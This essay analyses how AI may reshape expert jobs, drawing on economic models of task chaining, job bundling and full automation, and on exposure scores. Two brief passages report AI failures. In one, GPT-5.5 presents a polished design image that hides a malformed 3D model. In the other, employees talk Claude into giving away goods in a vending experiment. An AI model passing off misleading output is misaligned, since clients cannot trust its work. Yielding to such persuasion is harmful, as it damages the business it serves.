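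Goldfarb describes an official at a large health-care organisation whose job has already moved in this direction. He used to build AI tools. Now 20 or more people offer him tools every week, and he chooses one or two. He has to know which decisions his colleagues will delegate, who has the power to resist a change, and who would be unhappy with it but unable to resist. Very little of this is written down, so an AI system would have trouble learning it.

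The argument is more convincing about deciding than about delivering. AI already does much of the testing and fault-finding in the bottom layer. Responsibility for the result is harder to hand over, because a bank whose payment system fails wants a person who can explain the failure and answer for it. But one engineer might take responsibility for work that used to occupy five, so the need for accountability protects the role better than the number of jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something similar, since they plan a further essay on why individual engineers may have rocky careers even if overall demand is healthy.

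Mathematics has comparable layers, with proving in the middle and delivery, which includes checking, explanation and teaching, at the bottom. Delivery may protect mathematicians less than it protects engineers, because computers can check formal proofs, but no test can establish that a program does everything its users need. However, a theorem that nobody understands has limited use for other mathematicians. If universities value understanding as well as proof, explanation could become the bottleneck.

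### The last 10 percent

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this view at a briefing in New York on 5 May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei credited Imas and the economist Torsten Slok with the argument. Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed.

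The O-ring formula shows that the remark depends on machines doing their tasks as well as the worker did. If a job has ten equal tasks and machines do nine of them equally well, output rises tenfold. If machine quality is only 0.9 of the worker's, output rises less than fourfold, because the losses on the nine tasks multiply. At a quality of about 0.77, the gain disappears. The worker can prevent these losses by checking the machine's work, but that takes time. If a project used to take ten hours and she now spends one hour on her own part and 0.9 hours checking the rest, she becomes about five times as productive instead of ten.

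Amodei's account and the O-ring model also differ on how workers use the freed time. In the model, the worker makes one product better, while in Amodei's account she makes ten times as many. A lawyer, for example, could prepare one case more thoroughly or take on nine more clients. Better work pays off only if clients can recognise it and will pay for it, and more work pays off only if there are more clients.

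Gans took up the remark because it leaves open whether the last 10 percent becomes a better job or a smaller one done by fewer people. He proposes six questions to decide which. The table gives provisional answers for the two professions.

| Gans's question | Software engineers | Research mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are exposed? | Coding above all, then testing | Proving, literature searches and much of the checking |
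| What expertise remains? | Structuring large systems and working out what users need | Choosing problems and judging which results matter |
| Does freed attention improve quality? | Probably, in design and review | Probably, in explanation and advising; less clearly in choosing problems |
| Will employers redraw the job? | Some already combine engineering with work for clients | Slowly, because one post covers research and teaching |
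| How elastic is demand? | It depends on customers and varies by product | Budgets respond little to cheaper proofs |
| What do the data miss? | Intensity of work and time on enjoyable tasks | Standing, and the division of time between research and other duties |

On the fourth question, Gans points out that employers can redesign a job in opposite ways. When AI reads the scans, a hospital might ask its radiologists to both consult with other doctors and oversee the AI model, or it might have a separate specialist oversee the model. The first arrangement rewards people with a broad range of skills, while the second rewards those who are especially good at one thing.

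Amodei qualified his optimism. He said AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption" before the economy adjusts. Companies can also choose to do the same work with fewer people. His public position has shifted several times. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In June 2026, a month after the New York briefing, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) stated that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology". Because Anthropic sells the technology, Amodei's remark is more useful as a clear statement of the mechanism than as a forecast.

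### Who gets the gain

A worker's pay may not rise even when her output does. The O-ring model explains why the remaining work becomes more valuable, but how much of that value she receives depends on how many other people can do the work.

Job advertisements offer some support for the optimistic view. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in *The Remainder Effect* that after automating, firms asked applicants for more of the detailed skills that largely determine pay. This fits the idea that the remaining tasks require more skill, but it does not show that existing staff had those skills or received raises. The study also predates today's AI.

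Two other papers give reasons for doubt. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, use a business-cycle model to argue that the threat of automation weakens workers in pay negotiations, and an employer can use that threat before any machine has taken over the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. Their model predicts that firms will automate the best-paid of these tasks first, because that saves the most money, and that workers will lose the premium. This makes highly paid engineers an attractive target for automation.

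Demand is another limit. Companies whose customers want little extra software will need fewer engineers, however valuable the remaining tasks are. University mathematicians are less exposed to falling prices, but they also have less to gain. Better research may bring them standing, grants or an offer from another university, but their salaries will not rise in proportion.

### Whether the last task stays human

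In the model, the worker is protected only while the machine is worse than a person who concentrates on one task. For the four-task example, the table compares the best output with the worker to the output of machines alone, assuming machines are free. The difference is the most an employer would pay to keep her.

| Machine quality | Best output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What the worker adds |
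|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150.1 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

At first, better machines make the worker far more valuable, because they raise the value of everything that depends on her. Her contribution peaks at a machine quality of 3 and falls to zero at 4. Pay could rise for years before such a fall, so rising pay is weak evidence that a job is safe.

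An employer may also replace her before the machine reaches a quality of 4, to save on her pay. At a quality of 3, replacing her cuts output from 108 to 81, a loss of 27. If she earns 30, the employer still gains 3 by replacing her. The more of the gain she receives as pay, the sooner it becomes profitable to replace her.

Imas also argues that employers have the strongest reason to automate the last task that keeps a worker employed, because doing so saves the worker's salary. If automating a task costs $10 million, the firm saves the salary when no other task needs a person, but must keep paying it when 19 others do. Imas thinks this threatens jobs built around a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, more than jobs like management consulting, which combine seven or eight. By this reasoning, engineers and mathematicians are fairly well placed, since both jobs contain many different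 tasks.

Cost can also keep a person in the job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates when automation with computer vision is worthwhile. It describes work that machines could technically do but that firms would only partly automate, because building a good enough model cost too much and people still had to interpret the results. The cost barrier is lower where firms can rent a general-purpose AI system instead of building their own.

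Firms may also find a way around the bottleneck. In Justified Posteriors' *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Benzell and his co-host Andrey Fradkin judged that O-ring reasoning applies well to individual workers but much less well to whole economies, because firms can reorganise work and customers can switch to other products. For example, a company that cannot automate the review of complicated code might choose simpler designs that need less review. Their judgement is an informed guess, as Goldfarb himself says economists do not yet have good data on how strongly the tasks within a job depend on one another. He suspects this varies a great deal between jobs.

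Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that Claude, the company's AI model, does not handle all the tasks of any job in the O*NET catalogue (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He also found that users with more expertise in a subject succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes, so expertise is still valuable even in tasks that people share with AI. But these findings describe how people used Claude up to mid-2026, and Goldfarb accepts that with enough data machines could learn to predict human judgement too.

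## The view that partial automation is a stage before automation of the whole job

The O-ring example ended with a machine good enough to do the worker's last task. People who hold the third view expect expert jobs to reach that point. They think AI can do tasks but not whole jobs because today's models are limited, and they expect better models to do the whole job.

### Why pay can rise first and stall later

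Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models production that needs two kinds of work, where more of one kind cannot make up for a lack of the other. Within each kind, people and machines can replace each other. He compares an economy where machines can do only one kind of work with one where they can do both.

Take an invented consultancy whose output depends on the amount of analysis, a, and of advice to clients, b:

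output = 2ab / (a + b).

The staff can supply one unit of work in total. Without machines, the staff split their time equally between analysis and advising clients, and output is 0.5. Each unit of machine capacity can do one unit of analysis. Under partial automation, machines can do only analysis. Under full automation they can also advise clients, but each unit of advice takes four units of capacity. The wage and the price of machine capacity each equal what one more unit would add to output.

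| Machine capacity | Output, partial | Staff pay, partial | Output, full | Staff pay, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (100%) | 0.5 | 0.5 (100%) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 (50%) | 1 | 0.5 (50%) |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 (67%) | 1.33 | 0.89 (67%) |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.58 (89%) | 2.67 | 0.89 (33%) |
| 98 | 1.98 | 1.96 (99%) | 22.67 | 0.89 (4%) |

The percentages are the staff's share of output. At first the machines only push people out of analysis and into advising, so pay stays flat. Once everyone advises, each further machine makes advice scarcer and pay rises. Under partial automation it keeps rising, but output can never pass 2, because there are only so many people to give advice. Under full automation the machines start advising at a capacity of 2. Output then grows without limit and pay stops at 0.89. (If people and machines are imperfect substitutes, Growiec finds that pay still rises, but more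 slowly than output.)

Pay can rise at first in either case, because the two are identical up to a capacity of 2. Pay can also fall suddenly. If machines cannot advise until capacity reaches 8, pay then drops from 1.58 to 0.89 while output rises by half.

Growiec also considers a version of the model in which people choose how much to work. They work more under partial automation and less under full automation. But households in this version receive the income from the machines, so people stop working partly because they can afford to, a choice that an engineer with no stake in an AI company would not have.

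The model also gives reason to doubt that new tasks will replace the old ones as work for people. Growiec points out that Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect assumes that people are the first to do new tasks. If AI can do a new task from the day it appears, that task creates no work for people.

Growiec's historical examples are less convincing than his model. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram and sold it two years later for over a billion dollars. Borders automated its inventory and invoices but lost to Amazon. Growiec describes Amazon as delivering a book without any human input, but its warehouses employ many people. The examples do show that full automation may come from a new company with a different product while the old company is still improving its staff's tools.

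### How one check can replace three

Machines need not be better than people at every step to take over a sequence of steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why. In their model, a worker can do each step by hand or give it to AI, check the result and try again until it is right. If AI does several adjacent steps, the worker checks only the last result. They call such a run of steps a chain. Its expected cost in the worker's time is

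t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where t is the time for one prompt and one final check, and each q is the chance that AI gets a step right. The paper gives an example with three steps, shown here with its units of time as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check once | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
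| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Doing all three steps by hand takes 39 minutes, and giving them all to AI with a check after each step takes 42.4. If the worker chooses step by step, the best option is to use AI only for step 3, which brings the total to 35.4 minutes. With a single check at the end, AI gets all three steps right about 26 percent of the time, so the worker needs 3.9 attempts on average at 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. In this arrangement AI also does step 2, even though it usually fails at that step and a person is almost twice as fast. Doing step 2 by hand would break the chain, and the worker would again have to spend 25 minutes on step 1.

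The result assumes that the final check takes no longer after three steps than after one, but the chain in this example is still the better choice if the check takes up to 9 minutes. The assumption that the check catches every failure matters more. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was malformed. A client who checked only the picture would have accepted the design.

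Chains should therefore grow longest where the final check is easy and reliable. Formal proofs are the extreme case, and tests provide a partial check for software. There is no comparable check for the choice of a research problem, because it can take years to find out whether the choice was good.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does them as a chain and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing, where research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with tutoring, where such work alternates with diagnosing what a student has misunderstood. They expect that if AI takes over any of tutoring, it will take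 over all of it.

Progress in this model comes in jumps. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. It then uses AI for the easier step only, and each improvement in quality saves less additional time than the last. When quality reaches about 0.92, the firm chains both steps and the savings accelerate. Gans and Goldfarb's model also produces sudden changes, but they come from how the worker divides her time.

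To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET catalogue of tasks with records published in 2025 of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put the tasks in order. They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

Tasks done with AI clustered together. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in occupations and 1.16 in business processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled data. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighboring task was too, controlling for the occupation family or the type of task. Whether tasks two places away were done with AI made no clear difference. Business processes whose steps exposed to AI were scattered used AI for fewer of those steps, but the researchers could not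 detect this effect across occupations.

These findings are associations, and runs of 1.45 tasks are much shorter than whole jobs. The records show that people used Claude for neighbouring tasks, but not whether they let one result feed into the next unchecked. They are better evidence that AI spreads between adjacent tasks than that it does so by reducing the number of checks.

In the model, even the longest chain of automated steps ends with a person who checks the result. That person needs only the skill to judge the final output, because the steps inside the chain require no human skill. A profession could therefore keep a person on every project and still require much less expertise.

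### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, begins with the possible endpoint of this process. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, his definition of artificial general intelligence, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He then asks what people would do and earn.

Whether partial automation leads to automation of the whole job depends on whether the economy can keep growing without more of that kind of work. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if growth requires more of it, whether people or machines do it. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, security and science. He calls work "supplementary" if its supply can stay fixed without holding back growth or making the work ever more expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support,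 judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

All essential work is eventually automated, at least in part. If people alone did some of that work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back. Computing power would then become more valuable for that work than for any other, so companies would shift it there.

People can still work alongside the machines, but their pay then depends on how much computing they save:

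pay = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do the same work.

Suppose reproducing an hour of an engineer's work takes 30 units of computing, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. Then the engineer earns $60 an hour. A company would not pay more, because it could use the computing instead, and competition keeps pay from falling below that. If the economy then grows tenfold by adding computers, she still earns $60. If better algorithms halve the computing needed, she earns $30, unless computing becomes more valuable.

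The same calculation explains why some work may stay human. If a hotel can hire a receptionist for $25 an hour and the computing needed to replace her would produce $60 of output elsewhere, AI could do her job but using it there would be wasteful. Only supplementary work can stay exclusively human for this reason, and it always pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a stronger claim than the paper, which says only that much of today's work "may never be automated".

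Software that runs power grids and payment systems would presumably count as essential. Mathematics might or might not, since Restrepo lists science as essential but doubts that academic economics is. Mathematicians might keep proving theorems by hand if nobody thought automating the work was worth the computing power, but that would protect their work better than their pay or standing.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero because total output grows with computing while pay does not. He gives no date for this. He cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which would make the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work, but on these figures the world's computers have far less capacity than the brains of billions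 of workers.

The path to full automation depends on whether computing or algorithms are the limit. If computing is scarce, companies automate gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. If computing is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, each new ability spreads at once. Workers with a skill that machines still lack earn a large premium, which they lose suddenly when AI can do the last task that uses that skill.

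Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group earn more than they would have without AI, since otherwise some of them could set up a separate economy without it and earn their old wages. In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers would be moving from partial automation to full. Both points hold in the consultancy example, where staff earn 0.5 before machines, up to 1.58 under partial automation and 0.89 under full automation.

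Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will become cheap enough soon. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than automation for many computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the cost of replacing an expert could fall quickly even with no new computers.

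### Work with no clear brief

The best reply to all three models is that they assume a job is a list of steps known in advance. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* argues that AI systems complete tasks but don't pursue goals as people do. It gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court. The steps all change, but the lawyer still knows what she is trying to achieve.

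Tests from early 2026 fit this description. On professional tasks with fixed steps, the best models succeeded between 64 and 78 percent of the time, depending on the field. When they had to switch between applications and complex files, they succeeded only about 25 percent of the time, and often failed because they lost track of the task. The scores are out of date, but the drop shows how much a test with fixed steps can overstate a model's ability.

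The same article describes an office vending business that Anthropic gave Claude to run, which is usually cited as an example of AI's limits. Employees talked Claude into stocking tungsten cubes and giving away goods, and the business lost money for months. Anthropic then fixed much of the problem by adding a second AI to act as chief executive and dividing the work between the two, and the business began to make a profit.

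Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, has developed the argument furthest. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) quotes his example of a head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, negotiates the plans with workers and managers, and finds the resources to carry them out. Much of this depends on local knowledge that nobody has written down. Garicano says AI makes "codified knowledge: textbooks, proofs, syntax" cheap, and this covers much of what mathematicians and programmers spend years learning. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, he applies the distinction within one profession, arguing that a consultant who spends half her time building relationships with clients is much less exposed to automation than one who only produces slides.

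Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can work without a person, and compares it to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. Messier jobs have a higher threshold, but better models could still reach it. Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano does not think an unpredictable, social job is automatically safe, and gives store greeters and receptionists as examples.

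Garicano's case for authority is different because it does not depend on what AI can do. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argues that people share private information only with those they trust, that someone must be liable when things go wrong, and that people who cannot judge a decision want a fair process behind it. Customers may also prefer a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch to see them struggle. Restrepo replies to such cases that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that never tires and is available at any hour. That is plausible where people want a result, such as relief from anxiety, but not where they want to see a human achieve something. Mathematics involves both, since its users want true theorems and many mathematicians admire the people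 who find them.

The best available measure of whole pieces of work is the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to web applications. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety reports that the share of projects on which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent in under eight months. Longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, which is evidence against the idea that AI can do individual tasks but fails at larger pieces of work.

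Two other details support the sceptics. An AI judge accepted two to three times as many of the newest models' results as human judges did, so people still need to check the work. The best model had a budget of up to $150 a project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result could cost about $950, compared with an average human price of about $580.

Every project also came with a written brief, so someone had already decided what the client needed. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI could automate a whole profession. The index is good evidence of how well AI carries out a project that has already been specified, but it does not show whether AI could handle a client who changes her mind.

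### What each side predicts

Some of the predictions are compatible. Garicano expects only a few percent of jobs to consist of clean, checkable tasks. He expects work based on authority and relationships to keep a double-digit share, and most careers to lie in between, with AI helping people do them. Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income will fall towards zero, but he allows that many people may go on working. Both could be right if most people had jobs but together earned a tiny share of total income, so counting jobs will not be enough to decide between them.

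| Measure | If partial automation is only a stage | If messy work stays human |
|---|---|---|
| Steps AI completes between human checks | Keep increasing until one check covers a whole project | Stop increasing where goals change during the work |
| Projects without a clear brief | AI catches up after a delay | A large gap remains even when scores on clear briefs are high |
| New tasks | AI does them from the start | People do them first |
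| Pay for the remaining human work | Rises, then stalls or falls towards the cost of computing | Keeps rising as AI improves |
| Labour's share of income | Eventually falls towards zero | Stays substantial |

For software engineers, the second row would be the earliest useful sign. If companies let AI systems deal directly with users, settle conflicting requests and change live products without an engineer, that would be strong evidence for the stage view. For mathematicians, the equivalent would be AI that chooses its own problems and produces results that mathematicians build on.

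## Can the automated tasks be separated from the rest of the job?

Even when AI can do a task, an employer still has to separate it from the rest of the job by giving the AI the information the task requires, passing its output to a person and deciding who is responsible for the result. The three views make different assumptions about how hard this is. In Autor and Thompson's account, newcomers can enter an occupation only if they can use the AI's output without the expertise to produce it themselves. In the O-ring account, the worker gains because one person still has to do all the remaining tasks. People who expect full automation assume that employers can hand over a job one task at a time until none remain. If tasks are easy to separate in some professions and hard to separate in others, each view may be right about some professions.

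### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, build a theory on the cost of splitting a job. In their model, a job has two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep the job whole and let AI help the worker with that task, or let AI do that task alone and pay a person only for the other one. They call the job a weak bundle if splitting it is cheap and a strong bundle if splitting it is expensive.

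An invented example shows where the line falls. A tax adviser earns $60 an hour and spends 30 minutes preparing each client's return and 30 minutes giving advice. AI costs $5 per client. If it helps her prepare the return, preparation takes 15 minutes and the client costs the firm $50. If AI prepares the return alone, the adviser needs c minutes to find out what is in it before she can advise anyone, so

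cost of the split job = $1 × (30 + c) + $5.

Splitting the job is cheaper when c is less than 15 minutes. The table assumes that c is 5 minutes in the split job, that the price equals the cost, and that 100 people held the job at first.

| | Human minutes per client | Price | Workers' share of revenue | Jobs if elasticity is 2 | Jobs if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | $60 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
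| AI helps, job stays whole | 45 | $50 | 90% | 108 | 82 |
| Job splits, same wage | 35 | $40 | 88% | 131 | 71 |
| Job splits, half the wage | 35 | $22.50 | 78% | 415 | 95 |

Splitting the job at the same wage reduces employment only when customers want little extra output. This matches the paper's condition that weak-bundle jobs start to lose work to machines once demand is inelastic enough. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that until then, people in weak bundles may have plenty to do. A strong bundle only partly protects employment, since the unsplit job in the example still loses 18 of its 100 posts when the elasticity is 0.5.

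The last row adds Autor and Thompson's effect. Suppose preparing returns was the hard part, and people who earn $30 an hour can give the advice. Pay then halves, so splitting the job saves money even if the new adviser needs up to 60 minutes to understand each return. An expert's high pay is therefore a reason to split her job. Garicano said in a talk summarised by Markus' Academy that the real threat to workers is unbundling rather than automation, because unbundling leaves "shells of jobs" that many people can do.

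Garicano is more hopeful about jobs whose tasks can't be separated. If machines do 99 of a job's 100 tasks and the last one needs a person, he expects that person to capture the income. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that pay will still be low if an industry needs only a thousand people for that last task and a million can do it.

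### What makes a job hard to split

People who do separate parts of a job have to coordinate, and the effort this takes can cancel out the benefit of specialising. Garicano imagines a historian who specialises in 13 May 1775. In Coy's retelling, whatever she gained in depth would be lost in coordinating with the specialists in 12 and 14 May.

Some jobs are hard to split because nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of a routine call about a software bug that turns out to involve a much harder problem with the account. His co-author Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate parts of calls from the routine ones would mean constantly switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination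 cost would be too high." That cost should fall as AI handles more of the delicate parts and fewer calls need to switch.

Doing one task can also make a person better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan more accurately after talking to the patient. In the Stanford paper on workflows described earlier, practice at one task similarly improves performance on related ones. In both cases, splitting the job lowers the quality of the work as well as slowing it down.

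Responsibility is harder to divide than knowledge or practice. If a person signs a document that AI drafted and it turns out to be wrong, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution failed. Garicano notes that the institutions that make people answerable, such as professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to build and have no equivalent for AI.

Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which software can do separately. Accountants work with the same figures, but they interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and can be held legally liable. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. Silicon Continent reports that 1.6 million people still held those jobs a decade later, and that official projections to 2034 show them growing by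 5 percent while the clerks' jobs shrink by 6 percent. The 1.6 million figure is stronger evidence than the projections, which are themselves forecasts.

Travel agents show what can happen when software takes over part of a job. Online booking replaced agents in searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment fell more than 60 percent from its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved into planning and luxury travel. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano concludes that the remaining agents kept the strong part of the bundle of tasks. Some of the rise may reflect lower-paid agents leaving, but either way the job became better paid and much harder to get.

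### When employers redraw the job

Employers can also move tasks between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how they decide which tasks belong in each job. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an expert is paid the same high wage even for easy tasks. A lower-paid worker could do the easy tasks, but would have to reconstruct what the expert already knows. Employers weigh the savings in wages against this extra work. Firms make a similar tradeoff when they set job boundaries in Demirer and colleagues' model.

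Suppose a software feature takes two hours of design and three hours of coding. A senior engineer costs $100 an hour and a junior $40. If the junior writes the code, he needs an hour to learn the design and the senior needs an hour to review his work. AI can now write the code, but somebody has to spend an hour directing it and checking the result.

| Arrangement | Senior's hours | Junior's hours | Cost |
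|---|---|---|---|
| Senior does everything by hand | 5 | 0 | $500 |
| Senior designs, junior codes by hand | 3 | 4 | $460 |
| Senior designs, junior directs the AI | 3 | 2 | $380 |
| Senior designs and directs the AI | 3 | 0 | $300 |

Before AI, hiring the junior saved $40, but with AI it is cheapest not to hire one. The senior engineer still spends three hours on each feature, so her job looks safe. In Gans's model, too, the forces that keep a top job's tasks together can preserve that job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

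The result depends on how much the person directing the machine has to know. If the AI could work from a standard design document, and someone paid $40 an hour could check its code without a briefing or a senior review, the feature would cost $240 and the employer would split off a new, cheaper job. Gans finds more generally that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen a job below the top rank when running the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has.

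AI can also change how work is divided between jobs without automating any task. A tool might write no code but explain the design to the junior and point the senior to likely faults. If it cut the briefing and the review to 15 minutes each, having the junior code by hand would cost $355 instead of $460, which would strengthen the case for hiring him.

Gans adds that small shifts in a job's boundaries can change what people do all day while saving the employer very little. Large changes in a company's jobs may therefore barely show in its accounts.

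### What exposure scores leave out

Researchers usually estimate which jobs AI will affect by scoring their exposure. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They took the work activities that O*NET lists for each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without reducing its quality. People and GPT-4 both acted as judges. The score for an occupation is a weighted average,

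exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where w is a task's weight and s is its rating. In the most widely used version, s is 1 if the language model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would need extra software around it, and 0 otherwise. The headline finding was that 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent had at least half.

Mathematicians ranked near the top for exposure. Some versions of the scores counted every task in their official description as exposed, even though GPT-4 could not do research-level mathematics. This is largely because the description consists almost entirely of reading, writing, calculating and reasoning with symbols, and a judge could easily imagine a language model speeding up each task. It also leaves out lecturing and supervising students, because most research mathematicians are classified separately as university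 teachers. AI can now prove theorems, which makes the high ranking look prescient, but the scores did not measure that ability.

The ratings are also unstable. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that gave the same instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Another study, by Frank and colleagues, found that exposure scores from different research teams were only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated. A combination of five sets of scores explained about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, much more than any one set did.

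Even with better ratings, a weighted average of tasks would not be a forecast. It assumes that every job is a weak bundle, whose tasks can be separated without loss. The average is the same whether the exposed tasks are adjacent or scattered, although Demirer and colleagues show that AI takes over adjacent tasks more easily. It also ignores which tasks require expertise. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that exposure therefore cannot show whether automation removes expertise, as in ride-hailing, or leaves it in place, as in accounting. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs do not break down into tasks.

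Exposure can also mislead studies of pay. In an earlier version of his paper, Gans argued that researchers can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong if they compare wages across exposed occupations and assume that each job still contains its old tasks. If a hospital splits one role into two, a skill that never affected the old wage may largely determine one of the new ones. The error can go either way, so researchers need to record how employers have reorganized the jobs.

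### Three professions compared

Radiology is a useful third case because radiologists need a licence. The table compares the three professions on the features that affect how easily an employer can separate a task from the rest of the job.

| | Software engineering | Research mathematics | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cheaply can someone check the output? | Tests catch many faults cheaply; unmet needs often appear only in use | A computer checks a formal proof; people check that it proves the right statement and judge its importance | A second reading costs about as much as the first; the truth may emerge only after surgery or months of illness |
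| How easily can someone else take over part of the work? | Easily for a well-specified function; with difficulty for an old, poorly documented system | Easily for a precisely stated theorem; with difficulty for a research programme | Easily for the scan; less easily for what the patient and surgeon said |
| Who answers for errors? | Usually the company | The author, mainly through reputation | The radiologist who signs, and often the hospital |
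| Does the work require a licence? | Rarely | No, though most research posts require a doctorate | Yes |
| What is the reward? | A wage, sometimes with shares | A salary, plus credit for discovery | A salary or fees |

Proving is the easiest expert task in the table to separate from the rest of the job. A formal statement specifies exactly what the machine has to prove, and a proof checker can verify the result mechanically. In the terms of the tax example, c is close to zero for anyone who can read the statement. Finding a good question is much harder to hand over, because much of what makes a question good is unwritten knowledge held by people who know the field.

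Universities could split the mathematician's job into teaching and research, since many already employ some people only to teach. But easily produced proofs alone give them little reason to do so, because they do not pay by the theorem. Automation could still reduce the credit mathematicians receive for discoveries. Garicano described a graduate student who told him that she could finish her doctorate in 10 days with AI instead of four years. According to Coy, he replied that everyone else could too, so a thesis of that standard was worth less than before.

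Reading scans takes only about 30 percent of a radiologist's time, as Garicano told Mounk, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. But the reading can be separated from the rest of the job. Hospitals have long sent scans to radiologists elsewhere, who report on patients they have never met. This weakens Garicano's argument that talking to the patient keeps the job from being split up, at least for routine scans. Licensing and liability probably do more to prevent that. They are strong protection, but legislators could remove them for a whole country at once, however messy the rest of the job is.

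Software engineers have little legal protection, and companies have bought code from outside contractors for decades. The tasks in an engineer's job are hard to separate mainly because they draw on what the engineer knows about a particular system and its users. AI gradually weakens this protection as coding agents become able to read an entire program and the records of why people changed it, but the engineer remains hard to replace where those reasons were never written down.

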